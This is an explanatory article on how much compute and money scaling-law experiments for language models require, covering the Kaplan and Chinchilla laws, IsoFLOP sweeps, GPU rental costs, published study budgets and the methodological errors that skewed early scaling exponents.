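# Compute requirements of scaling-law experiments and who can afford to run them

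## What scaling laws claim and what counts as a test

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts how well an AI model will perform from its number of parameters (the values adjusted during training), the amount of training data and the compute used in training. Researchers have fitted such laws to systems that recognise speech, play board games and model molecules, but the best-known ones describe language models, the technology behind chatbots. Developers use the laws to choose the size of a very large model in advance, because they can usually afford to train it only once. The laws also support the scaling hypothesis, the broader claim that more compute, parameters and data will keep producing better models. Testing that claim requires training models, often hundreds of them, and its stronger versions concern models that few organisations can afford to train.

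### Loss, parameters, tokens and FLOP

A language model assigns probabilities to the next token of a text, given the tokens before it. A token is a word or a fragment of one. The web text used in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) averaged about 1.4 tokens per word. Training adjusts the model's N parameters as the model processes D tokens of text.

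The loss measures how badly the model predicts text outside its training data. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, so lower is better. With natural logarithms, a loss of 1.69 corresponds to the uncertainty of picking among about 5.4 equally likely tokens.

Researchers count training compute, C, in FLOP, single arithmetic operations such as one addition or one multiplication. Kaplan and colleagues give a simple way to estimate it. Processing one token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes 2 FLOP. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change and costs about twice as much, another 4 FLOP. Hence:

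C ≈ 6ND

A model with 400 million parameters that trains on 8 billion tokens therefore needs 6 × 400 million × 8 billion = 1.92 × 10^19 FLOP. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) estimates that this model size is the best choice for that budget.

The 6ND approximation is good enough for most purposes. Hoffmann and colleagues compared it with an operation-by-operation count for six models between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters, and the two never differed by more than about 10 percent. It leaves out the part of the calculation that grows with the length of text the model handles at once. By Kaplan and colleagues' count, the omitted part equals the counted part when that length reaches twelve times the width of the model's layers, or about 98,000 tokens for a layer width of 8,192. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) therefore warn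 in *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of 51 papers on scaling, that 6ND may fail for models that handle 128,000 tokens or more. The omission hardly matters for most of Kaplan and colleagues' runs, which used a length of 1,024 tokens.

The compute an experiment needs depends mainly on the product of N and D. A model ten times larger that trains on ten times more text needs a hundred times the compute. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) report in *Small-Scale Experiments* that training one model with a billion parameters takes as much compute as training 64 models with 134 million parameters each, or 1,024 models with 34 million each.

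### The loss formula

The most widely used scaling law has the form that Hoffmann and colleagues popularised:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because no model can predict text perfectly. A/N^a is the loss added by having only N parameters, and B/D^b is the loss added by training on only D tokens. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

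Hoffmann and colleagues fitted E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Later analysts have disputed the exact values, but these still work as an illustration. For the 400-million-parameter model above, the formula gives 1.69 + 0.48 + 0.69, or about 2.87. A model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens takes about 30,000 times the compute. For that model the formula gives 1.94, only 0.25 above the floor of 1.69.

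Given a fixed budget, which N and D are best? The answer follows in three steps, which Lourie and colleagues also set out.

1. With C fixed, D = C/(6N). Every extra parameter has to be paid for in tokens.
2. Substituting this into the formula and setting the derivative to zero gives a·A/N^a = b·B/D^b. At the best split, one percent more parameters would lower the loss by as much as one percent more data.
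3. Solving for N and D gives N ∝ C^(b/(a+b)) and D ∝ C^(a/(a+b)). Both penalties then shrink at the same rate, so that L − E ∝ C^(−ab/(a+b)).

The last expression is a power law in compute. With the fitted values, its exponent is about −0.15, so using ten times the compute cuts the loss above the floor by roughly 30 percent, and halving that excess takes about 90 times the compute. The law thus predicts steeply diminishing returns, which is one reason testing it is expensive.

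Training that follows the best split is called compute-optimal. If a and b are about equal, N and D should grow at the same rate, so the ratio of tokens to parameters stays constant. In Hoffmann and colleagues' results, this ratio is around 20. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the parameter counts behind this figure were ambiguous by up to 15.2 percent, refitted the law under each interpretation, and still got about 20. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the optimal size needs at most about 20 percent more compute to reach the same loss. The compute-optimal split accounts only for training, so a developer who expects heavy use may prefer a smaller model trained for longer, which takes less compute to run.

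### The designs of Kaplan and Hoffmann

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. Their parameter count, N, excludes the embeddings, the tables that convert tokens into numbers. They varied model size, data, network shape and batch size (the amount of text per training step), and looked for straight lines on logarithmic axes. Their default schedule ran for 250,000 steps of about 524,000 tokens each, or about 1.2e21 FLOP for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The results fit straight lines closely. Doubling the number of parameters cut the loss by about 5 percent, and the network's shape had little effect. They recommended spending most of any extra compute on larger models. With ten times the compute, they advised using about 5.5 times the parameters but only 1.8 times the data.

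Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues at Google's DeepMind laboratory trained over 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They concluded that parameters and data should grow in roughly equal proportion. Later work has traced the disagreement with the earlier result largely to how each group trained its small models and measured their size. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best split in three ways. In one, they trained each model size in a fixed set for four different lengths. In another, they fitted the loss formula to all the runs together. The remaining method, the IsoFLOP sweep, has become a standard design.

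An IsoFLOP sweep fixes a compute budget and trains several models that all use exactly that much, from small models with a lot of data to large models with little. The formula shows what to expect. For a budget of 1.92e19 FLOP, Hoffmann and colleagues' fitted values give:

| Parameters | Tokens | Penalty for model size | Penalty for data | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 32 billion | 0.77 | 0.47 | 2.93 |
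| 200 million | 16 billion | 0.61 | 0.57 | 2.87 |
| 400 million | 8 billion | 0.48 | 0.69 | 2.87 |
| 800 million | 4 billion | 0.38 | 0.84 | 2.91 |
| 1.6 billion | 2 billion | 0.30 | 1.02 | 3.01 |

The losses form a valley, and its lowest point marks the best size for the budget. The valley is shallow enough that the 200-million and 400-million models differ in loss by less than 0.01, while Kaplan and colleagues estimate that changing a run's random starting point moves the loss by about 0.02. Experimenters therefore train models on both sides of the minimum and fit a parabola to the losses. They repeat this at several budgets to see how the best size changes. Hoffmann and colleagues used nine budgets, from 6e18 to 3e21 FLOP.

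The design works at very different scales. *A Large Scale Investigation of Scaling Limits in Chemical Language Models* (2025) used budgets of only 3e15 to 1e19 FLOP, over which the best model size rose from about 2.5 million to 700 million parameters. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) swept nine budgets from 3e18 to 1e21 FLOP for models that do not generate text strictly from left to right. It then extended the resulting line to 1.1e23 FLOP, 110 times its largest budget, to argue that LLaDA, an earlier model trained with that much compute, should have had 15 billion parameters instead of 8 billion.

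Hoffmann and colleagues tested their own projection. DeepMind had already trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. The new analysis implied that the same compute, 5.76e23 FLOP, would produce a better model if it were used to train one about a quarter of the size on over four times the data. They trained that model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, and it beat Gopher on nearly every task. This is good evidence about how to divide a compute budget between parameters and data, at about 190 times the largest budget in the IsoFLOP sweep. It is weaker evidence for the formula as a whole, because comparing two models shows which split is better but not whether the loss matched the formula's prediction. The two models also used different optimisers, the algorithms that update the parameters, and Hoffmann and colleagues found in their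 own comparisons that the one used for Chinchilla performed better. They acknowledge that they had only these two comparable runs at large scale and none at intermediate sizes.

### Three claims and the experiments they need

The scaling hypothesis comes in three versions. The weakest is that loss falls predictably within the range of model sizes tested. A stronger one is that the trend continues far beyond that range. The strongest adds that useful abilities, such as answering exam questions or writing working software, follow from the lower loss. People often cite evidence for the weakest version as if it supported the strongest, but each version needs its own experiment.

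To test prediction within a range, a researcher trains a series of models, fits the law to the smaller ones and checks its forecast against the largest. Lourie and colleagues fitted laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on models of 268 million. The forecast was accurate, provided they had first tried 256 combinations of training settings at each size. Li and colleagues found that most of the 51 papers they surveyed do not report validating their law in any meaningful way, and that only 13 involve training a model above 2 billion parameters. The expense of such a test comes from the number of runs, and a researcher can limit the expense by choosing a modest range.

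Testing whether a scaling trend holds far outside the fitted range requires a much larger run. The extrapolation factor is the compute of the run being predicted divided by the compute of the largest run in the fit. A test at a factor of 100 therefore requires a run that uses 100 times as much compute as the largest one before it. More small runs cannot replace it, because the curve may bend at a scale they do not reach.

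A scaling law might fail beyond the range of the runs used to fit it. Kaplan and colleagues noted that their trends contradict one another if continued far enough, and estimated that they must break down at or before 9e23 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten. Hoffmann and colleagues saw a slight curvature in their results, so projections from the smallest models differ from projections from the largest. Small models also give poor estimates of the constant E, because their losses lie well above that floor, yet E makes up 87 percent of the loss that the formula predicts at Chinchilla's scale. When Lourie and colleagues fitted the law to separate samples of 128 small runs each, the curves agreed near the data but diverged further from it, mainly because the estimates of E differed. Li and colleagues report no consensus on how far anyone can safely project a scaling law.

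Kaplan and colleagues left open whether a lower loss would improve performance on language tasks, and warned that smooth improvement in the loss might hide abrupt changes in what models can do. Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0 percent. That is encouraging, but two models of equal compute cannot show how a score depends on scale. Lourie and colleagues cite earlier work in which as few as 39 percent of tasks scaled reliably. They also rely on a finding that models with the same loss have similar abilities as long as their training data is the same. If that holds, loss is a sound way to choose between two designs trained on the same data, even though the finding does not let researchers predict which ability will appear at which loss.

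Experiments on abilities require the compute that extrapolation does, and more. If small models fail a task completely, their scores provide almost no information, so the series must include models large enough to show the ability. One run at those sizes is not enough to establish a trend. Because the link between loss and ability depends on the data, a new dataset may also require a new series.

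A university group can test predictions within a modest range. Li and colleagues trained their own models, of 12 million to 1 billion parameters, on a mixture of older graphics processors, and the smallest models in Lourie and colleagues' study train in under an hour on a single graphics processor. Testing extrapolation takes much more compute. A group whose largest run is a compute-optimal model with a billion parameters, about 1.2e20 FLOP, would need about 2.3e22 FLOP to match the factor of 190 in the Chinchilla test, enough to train a model with more than 10 billion parameters. Even that run would not show what happens near 1e26 FLOP, which is roughly what a compute-optimal model with a trillion parameters would need by Hoffmann and colleagues' estimates. Probably only the companies that build the largest models can pay for a run of that size, or for the several that a test of abilities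 would take.

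## What a scaling experiment costs in computing time and money

Dividing an experiment's FLOP count by the number of FLOP one graphics processor (GPU) performs in an hour gives the computing time in GPU-hours. Multiplying that time by the hourly rental price of a GPU gives the cost in dollars. By this arithmetic, a university group can fit a scaling law for a few thousand dollars, while a single run to test the law at 1e26 FLOP costs well over a hundred million dollars.

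### From FLOP to dollars

The conversion is:

GPU-hours = FLOP / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600)

Peak speed is the most arithmetic a chip can do in a second, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. For Nvidia's H100, a data-centre processor that researchers often use as a unit of account, the peak is 9.89e14 FLOP per second in the 16-bit number format common in training. Utilisation is the share of that peak a training run achieves. It stays well below 100 percent because the chip also spends time moving numbers in and out of memory and waiting for other chips. At 40 percent utilisation:

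9.89e14 × 0.40 × 3,600 ≈ 1.42e18 FLOP per GPU-hour

Researchers make similar assumptions when they estimate the cost of their own work. *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (Liew and Kato, 2025) assumes 400 trillion FLOP per second on H100s, 40 percent of the peak.

The hourly price is less certain. In mid-October 2026, an index of completed H100 rentals was at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The index gives more weight to large rentals, and the advertised median comes from only 36 listings. The examples below use a round figure of $2.50, which is slightly low. Every dollar figure would be about 10 percent higher at $2.74 and about 41 percent higher at $3.53.

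Newer chips do not necessarily lower the cost. Nvidia's B200 has a little more than twice the H100's peak speed, but by one measure it rented for $9.52 an hour in late November (EconoTimes, *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%*, 2026). At equal utilisation, a B200 would cost more than $4 for the work an H100 does in an hour.

### A worked example

An IsoFLOP sweep with seven model sizes at each of six compute budgets, from 1e18 to 3e20 FLOP, requires 42 training runs. If the best model at each budget is trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, these models range from roughly 90 million parameters at the smallest budget to 1.6 billion at the largest. The last two rows of the table show what two more budgets would add.

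| Compute per run (FLOP) | GPU-hours per run | Cost of seven runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1e18 | 0.7 | $12 |
| 3e18 | 2.1 | $37 |
| 1e19 | 7 | $123 |
| 3e19 | 21 | $370 |
| 1e20 | 70 | $1,230 |
| 3e20 | 211 | $3,700 |
| 1e21 | 704 | $12,300 |
| 3e21 | 2,113 | $37,000 |

The first six rows total about 3.1e21 FLOP, 2,200 GPU-hours and $5,500. A server with eight H100s would finish those runs in about eleven days. Adding the budgets of 1e21 and 3e21 raises the total to 56 runs and about $55,000, and the same server would need nearly four months to finish them all.

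The largest budget accounts for about two thirds of the cost in either version. Dropping the three smallest budgets would save only 3 percent of the six-budget total. Because each budget is about three times the one before, the whole sweep always costs about ten times as much as one run at its largest budget.

By this ratio, a validation run at an extrapolation factor of ten costs about as much as the sweep that produced the prediction, and a run at a factor of 100 costs about ten times as much. For the six-budget sweep, a run at a factor of 100 takes 3e22 FLOP and costs about $53,000. A group with roughly $50,000 to spare must therefore choose between extending the sweep by two budgets and testing the law it already has.

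Validation runs soon exceed university budgets as they get larger. The sizes in the next table are again based on 20 tokens per parameter, and the factors are relative to a largest fitted run of 3e21 FLOP.

| Validation run (FLOP) | Parameters | Extrapolation factor | GPU-hours | Cost | Time on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e23 | 29 billion | 33 | 70,000 | $176,000 | 3 days |
| 1e25 | 290 billion | 3,300 | 7 million | $17.6 million | 10 months |
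| 1e26 | 910 billion | 33,000 | 70 million | $176 million | 8 years |

At these prices, training Chinchilla on rented H100s would cost about $1 million, and repeating the comparison with Gopher from scratch about $2 million.

Rental prices only approximate what the largest developers pay. The research group Epoch AI notes in *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* that a company such as Google may pay less per hour for its own chips than a customer would, but that it also paid to develop them. The dollar figures are therefore best read as what an outside customer would pay.

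### Tuning and utilisation

The calculations so far assume that the experimenter already knows good hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training. Two important ones are the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters, and the batch size. A poor choice raises a model's loss for reasons unrelated to its scale, so a careful group tries several combinations at each point of the sweep.

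Each combination requires a complete training run. Trying 16 of them, say four learning rates with four batch sizes, raises the six-budget sweep from 42 runs to 672 and its cost from $5,500 to about $88,000. The cost of the eight-budget sweep rises from $55,000 to about $880,000. Lourie and colleagues tried 256 combinations, which would cost about $1.4 million if repeated at every point of the six-budget sweep.

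A group can save money by tuning only the five smaller budgets and projecting the settings for the largest one. With 16 combinations, this cuts the bill from $88,000 to about $32,000. But a bad projection would spoil the largest models, which are closest to the scale the law is supposed to predict.

Tuning on a small proxy model can take even less compute. *μP*, a set of rules for adjusting a network as it gets wider, keeps the best learning rate roughly constant. *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?* (2026) cites a case in which settings found on a model of about 40 million parameters carried over to one with 6.7 billion, for roughly 7 percent extra compute. But these rules apply when the width changes and the amount of data stays fixed, whereas a scaling sweep changes both.

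The cost of an experiment is inversely proportional to utilisation. If utilisation falls from 40 to 20 percent, the six-budget sweep costs about $11,000 instead of $5,500, and the validation run at 1e23 FLOP costs $351,000 instead of $176,000. The results are the same in either case because the training computation is the same.

Small models often leave much of a large chip idle because each step gives it too little work. This has little effect in the worked example, where the total would rise by less than a tenth if utilisation dropped to 10 percent for only the three smallest budgets. The effect is much larger in a study made up entirely of small models, because no large run accounts for most of the total. A researcher planning such a study should time a few short runs before assuming 40 percent utilisation.

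### What published experiments used

Some of the most expensive published work in this area is about hyperparameters. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale: Part I*, most of them at the Chinese AI company StepFun, set out to replace tuning with a formula, which they call Step Law. They chose a model size and an amount of data, trained models with many combinations of learning rate and batch size, and recorded which combination gave the lowest loss. The standard grid had eight values of each. They repeated this for models of 60 million to 1 billion parameters and for 2 billion to 100 billion tokens, and fitted two power laws to the results:

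learning rate = 1.79 × N^(−0.713) × D^0.307

batch size in tokens = 0.58 × D^0.571

For a model with a billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, the formulas give a learning rate of about 0.0016 and a batch size of about 1.1 million tokens. The team kept this case out of the fit and trained 120 models on it to find the true optimum. The formulas' settings gave a loss within 0.09 percent of the lowest. Each run needs 6e20 FLOP by the 6ND rule, so the check needs 7.2e22 FLOP in total. At 40 percent utilisation, that takes about 51,000 GPU-hours and costs about $127,000. Checking this single combination of model size and data therefore costs more than twice as much as the eight-budget sweep.

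In total, the Step Law team trained 3,700 models on about 100 trillion tokens, using nearly a million GPU-hours on H800s. The H800 is a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, with the same peak speed for this arithmetic but slower links between chips. The team put the cost at "over $1 million", which implies a price of little more than a dollar per GPU-hour. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, the cost would be nearly $2.5 million.

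Utilisation in the study was probably around 20 percent or less, unless the reported GPU-hours include work outside the 3,700 runs. The largest dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, had a billion parameters. If all 100 trillion tokens had gone through models of that size, training would have taken 6e23 FLOP, or about 420,000 GPU-hours at 40 percent utilisation. The reported figure is more than twice that, although many of the models were much smaller.

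Farseer, from an overlapping team, cost about three times as much as Step Law but used far fewer models. In *Predictable Scale: Part II*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained about 1,000 models in roughly 3 million H100 GPU-hours, costing $7.5 million at $2.50 per GPU-hour. The average model took about 3,000 GPU-hours, compared with about 270 for Step Law. At 40 percent utilisation, the total would be 4.3e24 FLOP, more than seven times the compute used to train Chinchilla.

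In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, the penalty for limited data shrinks at the same rate for every model size. Farseer lets that rate depend on the number of parameters. Measuring this dependence was expensive because the team had to train each of many model sizes on many different amounts of data. The models had up to 6.4 billion parameters, and each model size and each amount of data was about 1.4 times the one before.

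They then tested the fitted law on six runs outside the grid, including a model with 25.1 billion parameters. The law's error was 0.47 percent for that model and averaged 0.50 percent over the six runs. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, fitted to the team's data, had an average error of 2.68 percent. This is good evidence that the more flexible formula predicts better moderately far outside the grid. But the test model was only about four times the size of the largest models in the grid, so even an experiment costing $7.5 million did not test the law near the scale of the largest existing models.

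*Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (2024), a Google DeepMind paper, used about 10,000 training runs, more than either StepFun project. It examines how the best training settings change with model size under different optimisers and ways of setting up the network. An engineer outside the company estimated that the experiment cost about $13 million, or $1,300 a run. The estimate rests on many approximations and is a poor guide to what Google itself spent.

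Other groups have published scaling studies for a tiny fraction of these sums. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), most of them at Syracuse University, trained about 1,900 models for *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* and found that fits become fragile when every run uses the same ratio of tokens to parameters. The largest model had 77 million parameters. Pre-training, the main stage of training on text, took 3,624 GPU-hours for all the models together, an average of less than two GPU-hours each.

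Liew and Kato, at the company SB Intuitions in Tokyo, studied what happens when developers continue training an existing model or enlarge it. They report over 450 runs with models of up to a billion parameters, which took about 3,000 GPU-hours in total. For many of these runs, the team used a copy of a model saved partway through a longer run instead of training a new one from the start, so the number of runs overstates the amount of training.

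Two more studies fall in the same range. *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (Liew, Kato and a third colleague, 2025) examines how to turn a dense model into one that uses only some of its parameters for each token. It estimates that the main scaling law took about 4,900 GPU-hours. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) studies looped models, which pass text through the same layers several times. Its main grid has 116 runs, and the whole project took about 5,000 GPU-hours.

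The table prices each GPU-hour at $2.50, whatever chip the researchers used, except in the last row.

| Study | Runs or models | GPU-hours | Cost | What the total covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liew and Kato | over 450, many sharing a longer run | about 3,000 | $7,500 | Whole project, by a theoretical estimate |
| Kricheli and colleagues | about 1,900 | 3,624 | $9,100 | Pre-training, without pilot or failed sweeps |
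| *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* | not comparable | about 4,900 | $12,000 | Main law only, by a theoretical estimate |
| *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* | 116 in the main grid | about 5,000 | $12,500 | Whole project, with failed runs |
| Step Law | 3,700 | nearly 1 million | $2.5 million | The 3,700 models |
| Farseer | about 1,000 | about 3 million | $7.5 million | The roughly 1,000 models |
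| Google DeepMind's scaling exponents | about 10,000 | no comparable figure | about $13 million | An outsider's estimate |

The number of runs is a poor guide to how much compute a scaling experiment uses. Kricheli and colleagues trained nearly twice as many models as the Farseer team with about a thousandth of the GPU-hours. Large compute budgets go mostly toward bigger models and longer training.

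The totals are not precise enough for finer comparisons. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* mixes H100s with A100s, an older chip with about a third of the peak speed, so its 5,000 hours represent less compute than 5,000 H100 hours. Some published figures are also inconsistent. Liew and Kato multiply 3,000 GPU-hours by $2 and report about $10,000 instead of $6,000. The upcycling paper reports 4,900 GPU-hours, but the FLOP counts printed beside that figure sum to 7.1e18, which is only five GPU-hours at the stated speed. A sum of 7.1e21 would match, so the printed counts are probably too low by a factor of a thousand.

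### Runs that the totals leave out

When researchers publish the total compute for a scaling study, they often count only the runs in the final analysis. They also pay for pilot runs to choose a design, runs lost to crashes or unstable training, and runs repeated after they find a mistake.

Kricheli and colleagues exclude pilot and failed sweeps from their 3,624 hours, as the table notes. *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (2026), which combines a theory of learning with small experiments, lists about 1,100 H100 hours for its main results but gives no estimate for hyperparameter searches or preliminary work. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) is about models that first memorise their training examples and only later learn the general rule. It gives no total because it has no verified full count of the preliminary and failed runs.

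A project's unreported compute can exceed the compute it reports. Liew and Kato estimate the longest runs of their largest models at about 1e21 FLOP, or roughly 700 GPU-hours. With additional experiments and ablations (runs that change one ingredient to see what difference it makes), their estimate for the project rises to 3,000 GPU-hours. At the same ratio, the $5,500 sweep in the worked example would become a project of about $24,000. One theoretical estimate is weak evidence for a general rule, and the ratio surely varies with the team's experience and how new its method is. Still, a group that budgets only for the runs it plans to publish will probably run out of compute.

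The figure for *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* is more useful for planning because it includes exploratory configurations, failed runs and side experiments. But the paper gives only a single total, so readers can't work out what share went to failed runs. A team that keeps logs could easily break the total down into final, tuning, pilot and failed runs, which would help the next group decide how much to set aside.

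Epoch AI warns that its training-cost estimates for large models also cover only the compute for each system's final training run. The $176 million figure for a run at 1e26 FLOP likewise covers only one successful attempt and excludes the smaller runs a developer would make first to choose the run's settings.

A study's total can also leave out computing that an earlier project paid for. Farseer used Step Law to help choose learning rates and batch sizes, which avoided tuning about 1,000 models individually. Its total of 3 million GPU-hours does not include the nearly one million used to derive Step Law. Together, the two projects took nearly 4 million GPU-hours, or about $10 million at $2.50 an hour. A group whose architecture or data differ too much for Step Law to apply would have to pay for some of that tuning again.

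## Why small experiments can yield the wrong law

The two best-known scaling studies reached different conclusions about how model size and data should grow with training compute, C. In the earlier law, by Kaplan and colleagues, the best model size is proportional to C^0.73 and the best amount of data to C^0.27. In the later law, by Hoffmann and colleagues, both are proportional to C^0.50. For the compute used to train Chinchilla, the earlier law gives about 820 billion parameters and 120 billion tokens, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues chose 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. The earlier law influenced the size of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and of several later models, so its error led developers to train models that were too large for their data.

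Kaplan and colleagues' results fitted straight lines so well that the law looked sound. The trouble lay mostly with their smallest models.

### What went wrong in the Kaplan law

In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced the error, then removed it step by step. They trained 16 model sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, on two collections of web text, in over 900 runs. Kaplan and colleagues had found an exponent of 0.88 in their raw data and lowered it to 0.73 to correct for their batch size. The exponent in the reproduction started near 0.88 and ended near the 0.50 that Hoffmann and colleagues found.

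| Set-up | Exponent on OpenWebText2 | Exponent on RefinedWeb | Best tokens per parameter on RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan and colleagues' | 0.86 | 0.84 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Last layer counted | 0.70 | 0.71 | 9 to 232 |
| Shorter warm-up as well | 0.60 | 0.60 | 7 to 50 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run as well | 0.57 | 0.57 | 10 to 39 |
| Settings tuned for each model size, with no decay | 0.52 | 0.50 | 14 to 16 |

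The last layer turns the network's internal numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Its size depends on the vocabulary, so it makes up a much larger share of a small model than of a large one. Kaplan and colleagues left this layer out of their compute count, which understates training compute by about 10 percent for the larger models and about 90 percent for the smallest. The counted part therefore grows faster than the whole model as models get larger, which makes the fitted exponent too high.

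Warm-up is the opening phase of training, in which the learning rate rises gradually from near zero. Kaplan and colleagues used 3,000 steps of it for every model, or about 1.57 billion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 5 million parameters would need only 100 million tokens, so its whole training would fall inside the warm-up. Porian and colleagues point out that the original paper shows this problem, since the best number of training steps at many budgets was close to or below 3,000. Small models did better with extra tokens that carried them past the warm-up. This raised the best amount of data at small budgets, so as budgets grew, the best amount of data appeared to grow too slowly and the best model size too fast. Porian and colleagues instead gave each model as many warm-up tokens as it had parameters.

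The remaining gap came mainly from tuning. With a fixed batch of about 524,000 tokens, the best small models trained for only a few hundred steps. Porian and colleagues chose the batch size, the learning rate and one other optimiser setting separately for each model size. Extrapolated to about 23,000 times the largest compute budget in the fit, the resulting law for RefinedWeb predicted a best model size within 15 percent of Chinchilla's. The extrapolation is impressive, although the team knew in advance which result it was trying to reproduce.

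A plot of loss against compute would not have exposed these mistakes. The long warm-up and large batches raised the small models' losses, while the missing last layer made their compute look lower than it was. The two effects nearly cancelled, so the curve of best loss looked almost the same before and after all the corrections.

The errors were also cheap to find. Porian and colleagues used 1.54e20 FLOP for a single experiment with a constant learning rate and 2.04e20 FLOP to search for good settings. At $2.50 per H100-hour and 40 percent utilisation, each would cost less than $400.

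Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion with almost no training. They assumed Hoffmann and colleagues' loss formula was correct and used it to generate loss curves for 20 imaginary models, from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion. They analysed these curves as Kaplan and colleagues had, leaving the embeddings out of the parameter count. They got an exponent of 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which published constants they used, though the formula implies 0.46 or 0.51. As a check, they trained five models of up to 4.6 million parameters, which gave an exponent of 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without the embeddings.

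Pearce and Song's analysis also explains a disagreement about how fast loss falls as compute C grows. Kaplan and colleagues reported that loss falls as C^−0.057, using a formula with no floor. Hoffmann and colleagues' results imply that the loss above the floor E falls about as C^−0.155. When Pearce and Song fitted Kaplan and colleagues' formula to their own simulated curves, again without the embeddings, they got an exponent of about −0.07.

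Pearce and Song attribute most of the gap to parameter counting, but in Porian and colleagues' experiments, counting the last layer closes a little under half of it, and warm-up and tuning account for most of the rest. The results differ partly because Pearce and Song set out to explain the exponent of 0.73, which already included the correction for batch size. Both papers find that the learning-rate schedule, which Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected, matters little for the best split. Since Pearce and Song rely mainly on algebra and Porian and colleagues on hundreds of training runs, their agreement is good evidence that Kaplan and colleagues' exponent was a product of the method used to find it.

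### Errors in the Chinchilla fit

Hoffmann and colleagues' analysis also had faults. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the measurements from the original paper's plots and repeated the direct fit of the loss formula. The published constants fitted the recovered data badly and contradicted the original paper's other two estimates. Confidence intervals as narrow as the published ones would have required over 600,000 training runs, while Hoffmann and colleagues probably made fewer than 500.

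Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI found two causes. The algorithm that searched for the best-fitting constants had stopped too early, and the paper printed the constants with too few digits. For example, the exponent for data appears as 0.28 instead of 0.2849. The formula applies this exponent to 1.4 trillion tokens, so the rounding raises Chinchilla's predicted penalty for limited data by about 15 percent.

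The next table compares the recommendations that follow from the unrounded original constants and from the refitted ones, as Pearce and Song list them.

| | Original constants | Refitted constants |
|---|---|---|
| Floor E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Exponent for best model size | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Best model for Chinchilla's compute | 41 billion parameters, 59 tokens each | 73 billion parameters, 18 tokens each |
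| Best model for 1e26 FLOP | 420 billion parameters, 93 tokens each | 1.0 trillion parameters, 16 tokens each |

With the refitted constants, the optimal model is almost exactly the one Hoffmann and colleagues built. The correction therefore supports their practical advice but replaces their published formula.

A later check, *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026), started again from the published figure and found a central exponent of about 0.50, with a confidence interval about 0.045 wide, against a reported width of about 0.001. It also offers an innocent explanation for the narrow reported interval. Researchers often estimate uncertainty by refitting a law to random resamples of the data. If every refit starts from the original solution instead of from scratch, the results barely change, and the law looks far more certain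 than it is.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested how wrong Hoffmann and colleagues' parameter counts could have been without changing the advice, by deliberately distorting the counts and refitting the law each time. Multiplying every count by the same number changed the best ratio of tokens to parameters, but the ratio stayed constant as compute grew. Adding the same number to every count did more damage, because it changes the counts of small models proportionally more than those of large ones, as leaving out the embeddings also does. As the added number went from about −40 million to +40 million, the exponent for model size in the loss formula rose from 0.20 to 0.48, and the best ratio began to drift with compute.

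A reanalysis of the original Chinchilla runs concludes that developers can still rely on roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Because it reuses those runs, it can't show on its own that the advice holds for other data or training methods. Porian and colleagues partly address this with a reproduction that uses newer model designs and different text.

### Laws that depend on the choice of runs

These problems extend beyond two famous papers. Li and colleagues surveyed scaling-law papers and found that many omit details needed to replicate the results. When they refitted laws to public models and to their own, the conclusions changed with the training set-up, the choice of data points and the fitting method. They know of no procedure that guarantees a good fit, so they offer a checklist for reporting instead.

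A small experiment can yield the wrong law if it covers too narrow a range of tokens per parameter. Many researchers who accept the 20-to-1 rule train every model in their experiment at that ratio. This is sensible for training a single model, but when the amount of data is always 20 times the model size, the penalties for limited size and limited data shrink together, and researchers can't determine from the fit how much of the loss comes from each.

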